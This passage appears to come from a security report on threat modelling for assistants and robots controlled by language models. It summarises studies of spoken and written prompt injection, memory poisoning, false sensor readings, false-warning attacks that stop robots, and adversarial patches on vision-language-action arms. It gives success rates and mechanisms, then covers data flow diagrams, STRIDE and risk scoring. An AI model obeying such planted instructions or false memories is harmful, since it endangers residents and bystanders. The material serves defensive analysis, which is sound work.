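The conversation so far can also turn an ordinary word into a command. If an assistant has just asked whether to open the garage, it might open it when somebody in the room says "yes" to a person on the telephone. Other speech not meant for the assistant can also trigger actions nobody wanted. In a small pilot reported in *PromptShield Home* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026), a vision model that also received speech transcripts acted in 4 of 14 situations where it should have done nothing.

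A spoken sentence may also give an attacker access to more than the device's ordinary functions. *Skynet Starter Kit*, a 2025 conference talk by Qu, describes an attack on a Unitree humanoid robot. One spoken or typed sentence to the robot's language-model agent let the team run their own code on the robot with full privileges. Combined with a flaw in the company's cloud service, this gave them control of any Unitree robot connected to the internet. The talk's summary doesn't explain how the sentence worked or how often it succeeded. A designer who lists only the motors that a model can move would miss this kind of attack, because the model could also reach the computer that runs them.

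### What speaker recognition can do

Speaker recognition compares a voice with samples from known people. If ordinary software runs this check before a door opens and refuses unknown voices, it should prevent a television, a passer-by and most guests from opening the door.

Checking a speaker's voice against a list of approved voices does not stop a violent partner whose voice is on the list. A recording or synthetic copy of a resident's voice might also pass, and the laser method could deliver either one, since it can transmit any sound. The check also doesn't help when a resident makes an innocent request and the assistant then reads a stranger's calendar invitation, because the voice is the resident's but the instruction comes from the stranger.

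Verifying who is speaking also does not reliably protect a robot if the result reaches the model only as a label in its prompt. In *Semantic Denial of Service in LLM-controlled robots*, Steinberg and Gal (2026) tested four models as controllers of a simulated household robot. The prompt included a transcript of nearby speech, into which the researchers inserted an attacker's words. In one version, labels marked the operator's speech as verified and the attacker's as coming from an unknown speaker. The labels cut the attack success rate on InternVL3.5 from 11.8% to 4.9%. They made almost no difference on GPT-5 Nano, and attacks on Gemini 3 Flash and Qwen3-VL succeeded slightly more often with the labels.

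Steinberg and Gal also tried telling the models to act only on registered voices. With this instruction, attacks using the five most effective phrases still succeeded 57.8% of the time on average, down from 67.6% without it. A model that receives a transcript cannot check the speaker's voice, so software has to check it beforehand and enforce the result itself.

### Speech and false sensor readings on a simulated robot

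*RIPA* (Dorzhiev, 2026) compared attacks through several channels on a simulated TurtleBot3, a small wheeled research robot. The robot runs on ROS 2, open-source software whose components exchange messages. Its task was to move to zone A. Text and speech attacks counted as successful if the robot headed for zone B instead, and attacks on the range sensor counted as successful if it turned or stopped as the attacker wanted.

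| Channel | Models | Runs | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written text | Five | 100 for each of three attacks on each model | 83.5% on average, ranging from 0% to 100% |
| Speech | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 30 for each of three attacks | 100%, 100% and 96.7% |
| False LiDAR readings | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 30 for each of three attacks | 100% for all three |

The written attacks were a plain order to drop the task, a line made to look like a system message, and text inside the kind of markers that separate instructions in some models' input. Llama 3.3 70B and the much smaller Gemma 3n obeyed all three every time. Llama 3 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B never obeyed the plain order but always obeyed the other two. DeepSeek obeyed them 99%, 93% and 61% of the time, respectively. Model size did not predict resistance in these tests, but Dorzhiev tested too few models to separate the effect of size from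 that of training.

Each set of 100 runs repeated one piece of text, so even a 100% success rate is a poor estimate of how often a new attack would work.

The camera test was smaller, with only five images. Text-recognition software read all of them correctly, including a blurred one, and a filter blocked the four that contained attacks. The test shows that words on an object can reach the system intact, as the printed signs in CHAI did, but it didn't measure how often the robot would go the wrong way.

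To test speech, Dorzhiev generated spoken commands with software and transcribed each one once with Whisper, a speech-to-text model. Every run reused that transcript, so the results don't account for distance, echo or background noise. Whisper badly garbled the third attack and destroyed its markers, yet the robot obeyed in 29 of 30 runs, and the other run timed out. As clean text, the same attack had worked on DeepSeek in only 61% of runs, and another 15% timed out. Perhaps the transcription helped by removing the strange formatting and leaving the order to go to zone B. Designers can't count on poor transcription to stop an attack.

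LiDAR measures distance with laser light. In this robot, a program divides the surroundings into eight directions, describes each one as clear or close, and puts the descriptions into the system prompt. The robot turned left when false readings showed an obstacle ahead, and stopped when they showed obstacles all around. It also stopped when every direction except the front seemed blocked, although it could have driven forward.

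The perfect scores for LiDAR are less alarming than they look, because a robot ought to stop when its range sensor reports that it is boxed in. A conventional navigation program with no other evidence would probably do the same. Dorzhiev accepts that the result is expected, but treats it as evidence that nothing in the system checks the readings against anything else. The attacker must also be able to send messages inside the robot's software, and with the default settings that Dorzhiev assumed, anyone who can do that could command the wheels directly. False readings are harder to detect, however, because the logs show a robot responding sensibly to an obstacle. Turning on ROS 2's authentication would block this means of attack. The tests didn't use a physical robot or try to deceive a real LiDAR sensor from outside.

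### Why the filter missed the sensor readings

The filter in these experiments first applied rules, such as blocking any message that named both zones. It sent other suspicious messages to a second language model for a decision. The filter stopped all the attacks in their original form, but 58 of 570 disguised attempts still redirected the robot. Two of the 19 disguises accounted for all 58. Both got past the rules, so the second model never received them.

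The rule about naming both zones would probably also block harmless requests, such as carrying a box from A to B. Each of the 20 harmless commands in the test named only one zone, so the lack of false alarms does not show that the rule would allow such requests.

The false LiDAR readings bypassed the filter, which inspected user messages. Speech and camera text arrived in those messages, but the sensor description went straight into the system prompt. Part of the robot's system prompt therefore changed with every sensor reading, and anyone who could falsify a reading could change it too. Developers tend to think of the system prompt as their own text because they write most of it, so a threat model has to trace each part of the prompt to its source, including the parts that software fills in automatically.

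Moving the same filter to the system prompt would not solve the problem, because a false statement that something is close to the robot contains no hostile wording. Software could compare the statement with the camera image, or with a reading from a moment earlier, since walls don't suddenly appear on all sides of a robot.

Chepuri and Srivastava's AuthGuard-R design limits what a false statement can change. It labels every value with its source and specifies which sources may alter which parts of a task. A trusted range sensor may report an obstacle, and speech, camera text and stored memories may supply observations, but none of them may change the destination. The design would not detect a false obstacle, because the sensor is allowed to report obstacles. It also would not detect a false report that the way is clear, which could be more dangerous and which Dorzhiev did not test.

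### False warnings that stop a robot

An attacker who only wants to stop a robot doesn't need access to its software. Steinberg and Gal's main experiment used short phrases that anyone might shout in an emergency, such as an order to stop or a report of an overheating motor. In this attack, which they call *semantic denial of service*, the attacker uses the meaning of ordinary words to make a system unavailable.

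At each decision, the model received a picture of a household scene, the conversation so far, a task such as fetching a baby's bottle, and the speech transcript. It then chose one of 25 actions. With no defence, a single phrase drawn from the five most effective stopped the robot in 45% of trials on InternVL3.5, 70% on GPT-5 Nano, 71% on Gemini 3 Flash and 84% on Qwen3-VL. Without a phrase, the robot stopped in less than 0.5% of trials.

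Orders usually worked better than reports of danger. Across all the models and defences, a false report of a spill worked 2.4% of the time, probably because the picture showed a dry floor. A false report that a motor was overheating, which no camera could detect, worked 10.9% of the time.

Repeating a phrase did not reliably help the attacker, but adding a different one did. On Qwen3-VL, two different phrases stopped the robot in 90% of trials, compared with 46% for the same phrase twice. On Gemini, the gap was small for two phrases, but three different phrases succeeded in 98.3% of trials. Steinberg and Gal suggest that the models treat different warnings as independent evidence of one emergency. That is good practice when the warnings come from separate sensors, but a transcript doesn't show when one loudspeaker produced them all.

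Telling the model to distrust what it overhears, the obvious defence, reduced stops to 11.7% on average, but all four models then responded to fewer than 7% of genuine warnings. Qwen3-VL mostly stalled instead of stopping, acknowledging each false warning rather than continuing its task. It stopped, stalled or raised a false alarm in 98% of trials with an attack, but also in roughly two-thirds of trials without one.

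A cautious system is more exposed because the attacker is asking it to do what its designers wanted. Training a model to refuse harmful requests doesn't help, since stopping for a warning isn't harmful. The rule that signs may make a machine more cautious but never less doesn't help either, since it allows the machine to stop.

Caution here means how readily the system stops, which may have little to do with the model's safety training. Steinberg and Gal tested a version of Qwen3-VL with much of that training removed. The attacks worked 14.5% of the time on this version and 13.8% on the original, and the altered model often stalled without any attack. They conclude that the weakness comes mainly from the model's general tendency to follow instructions, but they tested only one model.

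A person near a robot can already stop it by standing in its way or unplugging it, as Steinberg and Gal acknowledge. But a hidden loudspeaker can play a false warning when nobody is there, and a compromised speech-to-text service could send the same warning to many robots at once. After repeated false alarms, people nearby may also learn to ignore real ones. An unnecessary stop would probably just delay a robot that carries parcels, but it could make a frail person miss a dose if the robot brings their medicine.

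### One stored entry and many later conversations

A false warning stops mattering once somebody clears it. An entry in an assistant's long-term memory can remain for months. This memory is a store of facts and preferences that the system can add to later prompts, so that people don't have to repeat themselves. An attack through it has three steps:

1. **Writing:** The assistant reads planted text and saves a false fact about the user.
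2. **Retrieval:** In a later conversation, software selects that entry as relevant and adds it to the prompt.
3. **Use:** The model acts on the entry as though it were true.

Embrace The Red's *Hacking Gemini's Memory with Prompt Injection and Delayed Tool Invocation* describes how Johann Rehberger planted false memories in Gemini. He asked it to summarise a document that contained hidden instructions. The summary ended with an innocent question, and when he answered it, Gemini saved false details about him, including a false age that it later repeated when he asked. Waiting for the user's reply got around Gemini's safeguard, as it did in the calendar attack.

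Google judged the likelihood and impact to be low. That seems fair when the saved entry is a wrong age, but less so if an assistant uses saved preferences to run the heating. Gemini displayed a notice when it saved the entry, which helps someone looking at a screen more than someone talking to a smart speaker.

*Hidden in Memory* (Pulipaka, Hlebik and colleagues, 2026) measured all three steps by planting instructions in documents such as news articles and legal filings. GPT-5.5 saved the false entry in up to 99.8% of tests. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was much more resistant to entries meant to influence its actions, saving 15 out of 200. When a separate program managed the memory, the whole attack succeeded in 41.0% to 73.9% of tests on conversation, depending on the model, and in up to 66% of tests on closely related actions.

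*A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM Agents* (2026) warns against treating the rate at which models use a planted entry as the success rate of the whole attack, which can be much lower. Suppose an assistant saves a planted entry half the time, retrieves a saved entry half the time and acts on a retrieved entry 80% of the time. The attack succeeds in 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.8 = 20% of cases. Once the entry is in memory, however, every relevant conversation gives the attack another chance to succeed.

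Filters on incoming data have less to detect once a false entry is stored in memory. *MemoryDojo* (2026) models an attacker who alters a tool's result during one session and changes nothing afterwards. In later sessions, all outside input is clean, and the false entry comes from the system's own memory. According to *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (2026), agents retrieve such entries without checking where they came from, and existing defences against prompt injection give only partial protection. The attacks it tested succeeded about half the time on average, and more often against agents that read and wrote memory more readily.

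*InjecMEM* (2026) describes an attack that needs only one interaction with the assistant and no access to its stored memories. The attack affects later requests on a topic the attacker chose but not most other requests, so an owner who tried a few unrelated ones would notice nothing wrong.

Applying these results to a home takes some inference. A planted memory entry might record that the resident likes the back door unlocked in the evening. A visitor could perhaps create it by talking to a shared speaker once, and the model would later receive it as the resident's preference. The entry would remain after a new conversation began, and after someone deleted any document or invitation it came from. Anyone investigating a door that keeps unlocking should therefore read the assistant's saved memories as well as its recent messages.

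### Device names, network names and logs

The attacks in this part are inferences from how device controllers work, and not demonstrated attacks.

A model can't turn off "the bedside lamp" without information about which device has that name, so device names are likely to be in the prompt for even the simplest request. The owner chooses most of them, but a housemate with access to the app can change them, and a second-hand device may keep the name its last owner gave it. If a new device supplies its own name when it joins the network, its manufacturer can also put text in the prompt.

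Anyone nearby can choose the name of their own Wi-Fi hotspot, but the name reaches the model only if the model receives a list of networks, for example when a resident asks why the internet is slow. A Wi-Fi name holds at most 32 characters in plain English, which leaves little room for elaborate instructions. A false alarm can still fit, since Steinberg and Gal's warnings were all five tokens or shorter.

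Hackers have already attacked a robot's network set-up without prompt injection. IEEE Spectrum's *Exploit Allows for Takeover of Fleets of Unitree Robots* (2025) reports a conventional software flaw in the Bluetooth interface that connects several Unitree robots to Wi-Fi. An attacker within range could take complete control of a robot, which could then infect others nearby. The flaw shows why a threat model should include set-up screens that people use once and forget.

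Logs can contain text from people who never gained access to the system. If software records the username from a failed login, a stranger can add text to the log by entering it as the username. Error messages from websites and the names of visitors' phones may also end up there. The text has no effect until the model reads the log, for example when someone asks the assistant why the boiler stopped last night.

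Logs from an actual attack are riskier still, because they may contain the attacker's instructions word for word. If an investigator gives the logs to a second language model to summarise, that model could leave the attack out of its summary or, if it has tools, carry out the instructions again. The model should have no access to devices, and a person should check its summary against the original log.

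## Where trust changes between perception and motion

A list of injection channels shows where an attacker's words can get in, but not what they pass through on the way to a motor or where software could have stopped them. Engineers work this out with a *data flow diagram*, a drawing of a system's parts and the data that moves between them. Liebl, Ferguson and colleagues (2026), in *Introducing the Cyber-Physical Data Flow Diagram to Improve Threat Modelling*, describe its four basic elements:

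- **External entity:** A person or system outside the designer's control, such as a visitor or the company that runs the language model.
- **Process:** Running code, such as the program that assembles the prompt.
- **Data store:** A place where data stays, such as the assistant's saved memories.
- **Data flow:** An arrow that carries data from one of these to another.

Security specialists later added the *trust boundary*, a line around parts that the designer trusts equally. Every arrow that crosses the line needs attention because it carries data between a trusted source and an untrusted one.

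### Drawing a diagram for a home assistant

Suppose an assistant reads the family calendar and can open the shutters. A designer could draw it in five steps:

1. Draw the external entities: the resident, anyone who can send an invitation, the calendar service and the model's provider.
2. Draw the processes on the household's own hub, such as the one that builds the prompt and the one that runs tool calls, and the data stores they use.
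3. Add the sensors and actuators, here a microphone and the shutter motors.
4. Connect the parts with arrows, and label each arrow with what it carries, such as "event titles".
5. Draw the trust boundary around the parts that the same person administers. For each arrow that crosses it, write down who could have composed what it carries.

The last step exposes the weakness behind the calendar attack on Gemini. A stranger may have written the event titles that arrive from the calendar company. The arrow looks safe because the connection is encrypted, but encryption protects the titles only in transit.

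The position of a trust boundary depends on the attacker. If the designer is worried about a burglar, the boundary can surround everything the household runs. That doesn't work for an abusive partner who holds the administrator's password, because the partner controls the parts inside. The designer should redraw the diagram with the partner as an external entity, and will find that some arrows that seemed internal now cross a boundary.

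People easily forget the third step. Liebl and colleagues asked 26 computing students to look for threats to Jaimico, a small shoulder-worn robot that works as a voice assistant and health monitor. One group had only the standard elements for drawing their diagrams, while the other also had symbols for communication interfaces and for "physical links", meaning sensors and actuators. In the standard group, 58% left the microphone out of their diagrams, compared with 7% of the other group. The students with the extra symbols also found more relevant attack scenarios, averaging 49.9 compared with 27.3 in the standard group.

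The software offered the second group ready-made symbols for a microphone and a loudspeaker, which may have reminded them to include both. A plain checklist of sensors might have helped just as much. A designer who leaves the microphone out of a device controller's threat model also misses an injection channel, so the designer needs either the symbols or a checklist.

### The six STRIDE categories

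The diagram shows where to look for threats, and STRIDE is a checklist of what to look for. Microsoft developed it, and each letter stands for a kind of threat:

- **Spoofing:** Pretending to be someone or something else. A laptop near a robot poses as the robot's server and sends it commands.
- **Tampering:** Changing data or code without permission. Somebody on the home network changes a heating request from 19 to 30 degrees.
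- **Repudiation:** Denying an action when no record can prove it. A resident turns off the heating in another person's room and blames the assistant.
- **Information disclosure:** Revealing data to people who should not have it. A stranger obtains the floor plan that a robot vacuum cleaner has made.
- **Denial of service:** Making a system unavailable. Radio interference stops a lock from responding to its owner.
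- **Elevation of privilege:** Gaining powers that one was not given. A guest who may control the lamps gets the assistant to open the garage.

Prompt injection fits the STRIDE categories awkwardly. Nagaraja and colleagues mostly classify it as tampering, but nobody alters a planted invitation. The stranger is allowed to send it, and it arrives as written, so a designer who checked only whether the titles had changed in transit would find nothing wrong. It is more useful to classify the attack as elevation of privilege, because the sender gains control of something. STRIDE also has no category for physical injury, so Nagaraja and colleagues add safety as a separate aim.

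In *STRIDE-per-element*, one of two ways to apply the checklist, the analyst checks each part of the diagram for the threats that usually apply to that kind of part. A process can face all six, a data store four, a data flow three and an external entity two. Nagaraja and colleagues' diagram of their ground robot has 6 processes, 3 stores, 26 flows and 5 external entities, which makes 36 + 12 + 78 + 10 = 136 checks. *TMAP* (2023), a threat-modelling framework for industrial devices, gives the large number of results as STRIDE's main drawback, because somebody then has to rate them all.

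STRIDE-per-interaction starts from the arrows that cross a trust boundary and considers each one together with the parts at both ends. Nagaraja and colleagues chose it to focus on the places where assumptions about trust change.

### Six crossings on a ground robot

The robot depends on an *edge server*, a computer that does much of its processing and connects it to a language model in the cloud. The server runs the user interface, the orchestrator, the sensor-processing software, and the components that build prompts and communicate with the model. It also stores the session history, a library of the robot's skills, and the standing instructions, including the safety rules. One trust boundary surrounds the server and another surrounds the robot. The operator, the cloud model, a camera fixed in the building, online services and the physical surroundings are outside both.

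Data can enter or leave at six crossings.

| Crossing | What passes | Main threats |
|---|---|---|
| **1. Operator and server** | Tasks go in, and status reports come back | An instruction overrides the safety rules, or a false report hides what the robot is doing |
| **2. Server and cloud model** | The prompt goes out, and a plan comes back | The plan is correctly formed but unsafe, or somebody alters it on the way |
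| **3. Fixed camera and server** | Video comes in | Writing in the scene works as an instruction, or an attacker substitutes another video |
| **4. Online services, and the server or the model's provider** | Queries go out, and answers come back | An answer contains false facts or planted instructions |
| **5. Server and robot** | Commands go out over a wireless link, and sensor readings and status reports come back | An attacker alters commands, repeats old ones or jams the link |
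| **6. Robot and surroundings** | Movement goes out, and observations come in | Signs, false GPS signals or phantom LiDAR obstacles misrepresent the scene |

At crossing 5, an attacker can record a genuine command and replay it later. An order to drive forward that was safe when the aisle was empty may be dangerous a minute later, when somebody is standing in it. The software would have to check the order's age as well as who wrote it to detect the problem. If the attacker jams the link instead, a robot with no rule for losing contact may keep carrying out its last command.

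An attacker could also falsify the reports sent back to the server. If a false report indicates that the robot has avoided an obstacle, the model will plan the next step as if it had.

### From an instruction to a movement

Nagaraja and colleagues also trace three attack chains through the whole system to show how one threat leads to another, which a list of threats at each crossing doesn't show. They didn't run any of the chains on a robot. They argue for each one from the diagram and support it with published attacks on similar systems or on language models generally.

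The shortest chain starts when an operator, or someone with an operator's stolen password, types a harmful instruction. The interface checks the instruction's form and passes it to the prompt builder, which adds it to the prompt alongside the safety rules. If the model follows the instruction instead of the rules, it returns an unsafe plan, which the orchestrator turns into commands.

The attack succeeds only if the instruction reaches the model, the model produces an unsafe plan, and nothing stops the plan before it reaches the robot. A defender only has to prevent one of these, but in this design no component independently checks whether a plan is safe. Each one checks the form of what it receives or passes it on, so safety depends entirely on the model's training, which the attacker is trying to defeat. RoboPAIR showed that such attacks can work on real robots.

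Nagaraja and colleagues chose to analyse a design that has no plan checker. They did not survey commercial robots, so the study doesn't show how many lack one. The diagram still helps show where a plan checker should go, which is between the model's reply and the wireless link, in software that the model cannot change.

### From a camera image to an instruction

In another chain, the attacker puts writing in view of the fixed camera. The server's vision software turns the video into a description of the scene, which includes the attacker's words. The prompt builder copies the description into the prompt, and the model may follow the words as an instruction. The resulting plan reaches the robot as before.

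The weakness is in how the system converts an image into language. An altered sign causes an older vision system to produce one wrong label, but when a language model plans from the converted text, an attacker's words can change the whole plan.

The conversion also hides where the words came from. The description comes from software inside the trust boundary, so the prompt builder may treat it like the operator's text. In Dorzhiev's tests, false LiDAR readings similarly became part of a robot's system prompt. On the diagram, the designer can mark each arrow after the conversion as untrusted if an outsider could have written any of the content it carries.

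This arrangement does have one advantage over a model that takes in camera images directly, because ordinary software can inspect the description and record its source before the model receives it.

### A poisoned answer that the operator cannot read

The last chain involves *provider-side tool use*, in which the provider's computers run a tool while the model is still writing its reply, so the operator cannot filter the result before the model receives it. Google offers both this and ordinary tool calls with Gemini Robotics ER 2, which can call Google Search or functions written by the robot's developer.

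Nagaraja and colleagues give an example in which an attacker has taken over an online knowledge base and added a false notice that the site has suspended its rules on avoiding obstacles. The operator gives the robot an ordinary task, and the model looks something up while planning and receives the notice along with the answer. Because the server receives only the finished plan, Nagaraja and colleagues conclude that it has no record that the model consulted anything.

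That claim is too strong for at least one provider. According to Anthropic's *Server tools*, the response includes a block that names the tool and gives the query. Anthropic's *web search tool* says a search returns each page's address, title and age, and up to 150 characters of any passage that the model cites. The page's content is encrypted, and Google Cloud's *web search* says the same about Claude models on its platform.

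An operator who keeps these records could therefore learn which outside page the model consulted, but could not read everything the model received. Opening the page afterwards may not show what the model received, since the page's owner can change it or show different versions to different visitors. For the model to cite the encrypted content, the operator's software also has to store it and send it back in later turns, without being able to inspect it. Other providers may reveal more or less, so the designer has to check what the chosen one returns.

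Data can also leave by this route. If an attacker has already influenced the model through another channel, the model may put details of the task into a query to a website the attacker runs. The query could also include other material from the prompt, such as the session's history and the safety rules.

The exchange between the model's provider and the online service crosses neither trust boundary, because both are outside. A designer who examined only the arrows that touch a boundary would leave it out. Nagaraja and colleagues include it because its result ends up in the plan, and the same reasoning applies in a home. The diagram should show an arrow between two outside parties whenever its content can come back into the system.

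### Finding the cause afterwards

If the ground robot drives into somebody, the operator may have ordered it, a sign may have redirected the model, the model may have made a mistake, or someone may have altered the command on the wireless link. An investigator can tell these apart only by comparing what went in and out at each trust boundary. If the server's log contains an order to stop and the robot's log contains an order to go, the command changed between them. If both logs contain the order to go, the investigator next reads the plan, and then the prompt that produced it.

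In the system that Nagaraja and colleagues analyse, the investigator couldn't rely on any of these records, because no component keeps a *tamper-evident log*, in which later changes can be detected. Such a log commonly stores a short code with each entry, computed from that entry and the previous code. If someone edits an old entry, the codes after it no longer match. A digital signature can also show which component made the entry.

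Without such logs, an operator can deny having given an order and the model's provider can deny having returned the plan, with no evidence to settle the dispute. Nagaraja and colleagues trace all the repudiation threats in their analysis to the missing logs. The operator can't fix this alone, because the cloud provider gives no cryptographic proof of which reply it sent, and the fixed camera doesn't sign its images or their timestamps.

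Even a perfect log can prove that the camera recorded a sign, but not who put the sign there. Somebody who controls the whole log, such as an abusive partner who administers the system, can rewrite it and recompute every code. The designer therefore has to keep a copy of the latest code where that person can't reach it.

### What this diagram leaves out

Nagaraja and colleagues exclude three things that another designer may need to add.

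The paper does not analyse sound. It says that microphones would add threats at the crossings for the camera and the surroundings, but would not change the method. A threat model for a home assistant has to include sound, because speech is the main input.

The analysis covers only one robot. If several robots share a server or can message one another, the diagram needs arrows between them, because an attacker who controls one may be able to reach the rest.

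They also leave out tampering with the model before delivery. Hidden triggers like those in MuTRAP are easy to miss in a diagram of a running system, because the harmful data arrived before the system started. The designer can add the model's supplier as an external entity, with an arrow for each model or update it delivers.

### Moving the model onto the robot

Nagaraja and colleagues say that running the language model on the robot itself merges crossings 2 and 5 into a single trust boundary. Nobody can then intercept the prompt or the plan between the robot and the cloud, and the provider no longer receives a description of the scene. Both changes improve privacy in a home.

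But the first two chains hardly depend on the network. An operator can still type a harmful instruction, and a camera can still pick up a sign. If nothing checked the plan when the model was in the cloud, moving the model onto the robot doesn't add a check. The third chain changes more, because the robot's own software now has to fetch any outside information and can inspect it if somebody writes the code to do so. The move also puts all the processing on a small computer with limited power, and anyone who takes over that computer gets the prompts, the plans and the motor commands together.

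The number of trust boundary crossings is a poor measure of safety, because a designer can always reduce it by drawing one large boundary around every component, even though the system stays the same.

### When there is no plan to read

A vision-language-action model is a harder case because a single model does the work both before and after the point where a plan checker would go. *Vision-Language-Action Safety* (Li, Yin and colleagues, 2026) divides these models into three parts. A visual encoder processes the camera images, a language model combines them with the instruction and sometimes the robot's joint positions, and an action decoder produces the commands. The commands are numbers that specify, for example, how far to move the gripper. Many models produce several movements at a time.

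On a data flow diagram, everything between perception and motion is one process, with images and words going in and motion coming out. The designer can still draw a trust boundary between the model and the robot's controller, but only numbers cross it.

*Partially Observable Adversarial Patch Attacks on Vision-Language-Action Models in Robotics* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack tested on a real robot arm running OpenVLA-7B, a vision-language-action model that anyone can download. The researchers printed an 18-centimetre square pattern and mounted it in view of the overhead camera. A program had designed the pattern, which contained no instruction, to draw the model's attention away from the objects named in the request and make the arm's path more erratic. The attacker sees only the beginning of the task and cannot touch the robot's software, but needs information from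 inside the model.

With the pattern in view, the arm's success rate fell from 72% to 12% at putting a bottle into a pot, and from 58% to 8% at moving a toy tiger between two bowls. The team ran each task 50 times with the pattern and 50 without it. They don't report a comparison with a harmless picture of the same size, so some of the drop may have come from having any unfamiliar object in view.

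The team reports an average attack success rate of 81% on OpenVLA in simulation when the attacker saw the first 30 frames. Blurring or compressing the images barely reduced it. This rate counts every failed task as a successful attack, including tasks that would have failed anyway. On the real arm, the same measure would have given 28% and 42% with no attack.

The pattern also only made the arm fail. Stopping a robot from putting a bottle in a pot is a nuisance, although an arm that moves unpredictably near people could hurt someone. Other researchers have worked on the same weakness with different means:

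- *Exploiting Vulnerabilities* (2026) describes a textured ball, three centimetres across, that disrupts these models in a range of tasks.
- *Hidden in Plain Sight* (2026) designs patterns that steer the robot towards an action the attacker has chosen. One version assumes that the attacker can submit images and instructions to the model and see only the movements it returns.
- *Trajectory-Level Redirection Attacks on Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) examines small changes to the wording of the request. Each wrong movement changes what the camera sees next, so the effect of the altered words continues through the rest of the task.

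### Models that show an intermediate step

Some vision-language-action models produce an output that software can inspect before the robot moves. Depending on the model, this is a short text, a planned path or a box around the object to be picked up. *TRAP* (Huang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether an attacker could control this output with a printed pattern.

The first experiment tested how much the intermediate step matters. A model called GraspVLA received an instruction to pick up one object and an intermediate step that pointed to another. It completed the task in the intermediate step 94% of the time and never completed the one in the instruction. Two other models were less one-sided.

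In a test on a real robot running GraspVLA, the user asked for a carrot, and the attacker wanted the robot to pick up a knife. The attacker's pattern, laid flat on the table, redirected at least one intermediate step in 13 of 15 trials, but the robot completed the attacker's task in only 5. When the pattern served as a tablecloth with objects on top, the attack succeeded in 19 of 50 trials. A less conspicuous version, made to look like an ordinary picture, succeeded in 17 of 50.

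The attacker had full access to the model, and the attack worked much less well without it. When the team designed patterns on one version of a model and tried them on another version in simulation, the success rate fell from 48% to 18% for one pair and from 33% to 9% for another. Even the lower rates are a concern for companies that adapt a public model, since an attacker can download the original and design patterns on it.

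The intermediate step also made a defence possible. For GraspVLA, a separate program located the requested object in the image and compared its position with the box the model had drawn. This check rejected 92.5% of the attacks and took about a fifth of a second. It also rejected 13% of normal cases, which would annoy someone using the robot in a kitchen. An attacker might also be able to design a pattern that fooled both the model and the separate program.

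A separate planning model restores some readable text between perception and motion. In the design that Google DeepMind (2025) described, the planner gives the action model a plain-language instruction for each step, and a program could check these instructions. But the action model also receives its own camera images, so a printed pattern can affect it after the instruction has passed the check. The arm may reach for the knife when the instruction was "pick up the carrot". To catch this, the designer needs to check the movement itself, preferably with a sensor that the pattern cannot affect.

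## How to rate the physical consequences

A team can find more than a hundred possible threats in a data flow diagram of one robot, so it has to decide which to deal with first. Teams usually rate how much harm each threat could do and how likely it is, then combine the two ratings. Nassi and colleagues did this for the 14 threats in their Gemini study, including the calendar invitations that opened shutters and switched on a boiler. They adapted their scale from ISO/SAE 21434, a cybersecurity standard for road vehicles.

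### How the scale works

The rater first gives a threat four impact ratings. Each runs from negligible, which means no effect, to critical.

| | Minor | Moderate | Severe | Critical |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Financial** | Under $100 | Under $1,000 | Under $10,000 | Over $10,000 |
| **Operational** | Easy to undo | Takes some effort to undo | Takes a lot of effort to undo | The user loses something for good, such as an account |
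| **Safety** | Slight effect on the user's mood | Strong effect on the user's mental health, or a trivial one on the home | A change in the home that could lead to worse, such as a burglary | A threat to the user's life |
| **Privacy** | Harmless data leaks | The user's rough location leaks | Important data leaks, such as calendar events | Emails or passwords leak, or someone records the user live |

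The overall impact is the worst of the four. The rater then scores six factors from 0 to 3, where 3 is easiest for the attacker.

| | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Equipment** | A laptop or phone | A server or special radio | A cluster of AI chips | Tools that few groups own, such as government spyware |
| **Expertise** | A layperson's | A computing graduate's | An AI researcher's | A team of specialists' |
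| **Opportunity** | Any time | Often | About once a month | About once a year |
| **Knowledge** | Public facts | The user's email address | The user's password | How the assistant works inside |
| **Preparation** | Under a day | Under a week | Under a month | Under a year |
| **User's part** | None | Something users do often | Something users do rarely | A lot of cooperation |

The likelihood is the mean of these six scores. A mean of at least 2.4 is "very likely", at least 1.8 "likely", at least 1.2 "moderately likely", at least 0.6 "unlikely", and anything lower "very unlikely". A matrix then gives the risk.

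| | Negligible | Minor | Moderate | Severe | Critical |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Very likely** | Low | Medium | High | Very high | Critical |
| **Likely** | Low | Medium | High | High | Very high |
| **Moderately likely** | Very low | Low | Medium | High | High |
| **Unlikely** | Very low | Very low | Low | Medium | Medium |
| **Very unlikely** | Very low | Very low | Very low | Low | Low |

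### The window and the boiler

To open the window, the attacker needs a laptop (3) and a graduate's computing skills (2), and can attack at any time (3). The attacker also needs the victim's email address (2) and less than a day to prepare (3). The user only has to do something common, such as asking about upcoming meetings (2).

(3 + 2 + 3 + 2 + 3 + 2) / 6 = 2.5

That makes the attack very likely. The team rated its impact as critical, so the risk is critical too.

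They then scored it again, assuming Google had added five defences, such as asking the user before acting on outside data. They judged that an attacker would now need a cluster of AI chips (1), an AI researcher's expertise (1), knowledge of how the defences work (0) and several months to prepare (0). The other two scores stayed the same.

(1 + 1 + 3 + 0 + 0 + 2) / 6 ≈ 1.17

The attack is now unlikely, and the risk falls from critical to medium. This second result is the residual risk.

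The boiler has the same likelihood scores, but its impact is only moderate, so its risk falls from high to low. Nassi and colleagues rate its financial impact as minor because someone who is away might not notice for hours or days. A rough calculation supports this rating. A 3-kilowatt boiler running non-stop for three days uses 216 kilowatt-hours, which costs about $65 at 30 cents each, though a thermostat would normally reduce that.

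### Why the window counts as critical

The window's critical rating comes only from its privacy impact, because someone might take photographs. The team rated its safety impact as severe, its operational impact as minor and its financial impact as negligible. Without the privacy rating, the risk would be very high before the defences and still medium after them.

Using the worst of the four ratings as the final one makes sense, because a threat to someone's life should not look milder when it causes no financial loss. But the final rating doesn't show which kind of harm produced it. A designer who sees only "critical" might fit a better lock to a window when the main risk is to privacy and a curtain would help more. The scale also gives its top level both to a photograph taken through a window and to its own example of a life-threatening attack, the remote hijacking of a moving car. If both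 were unlikely, both would be rated medium. A team using this scale should therefore keep the four separate ratings next to the final one.

The privacy rating also depends on how many later events the rater counts. Opening a window leads to a recording only if someone is outside with a camera while the resident is in view, which is plausible on the ground floor and much less so on the tenth. If the rater counted only the movement of the window, the impact would be moderate at most and the risk high. Lowering the safety rating because only the shutters moved would not change the result.

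### The headline figure of 73%

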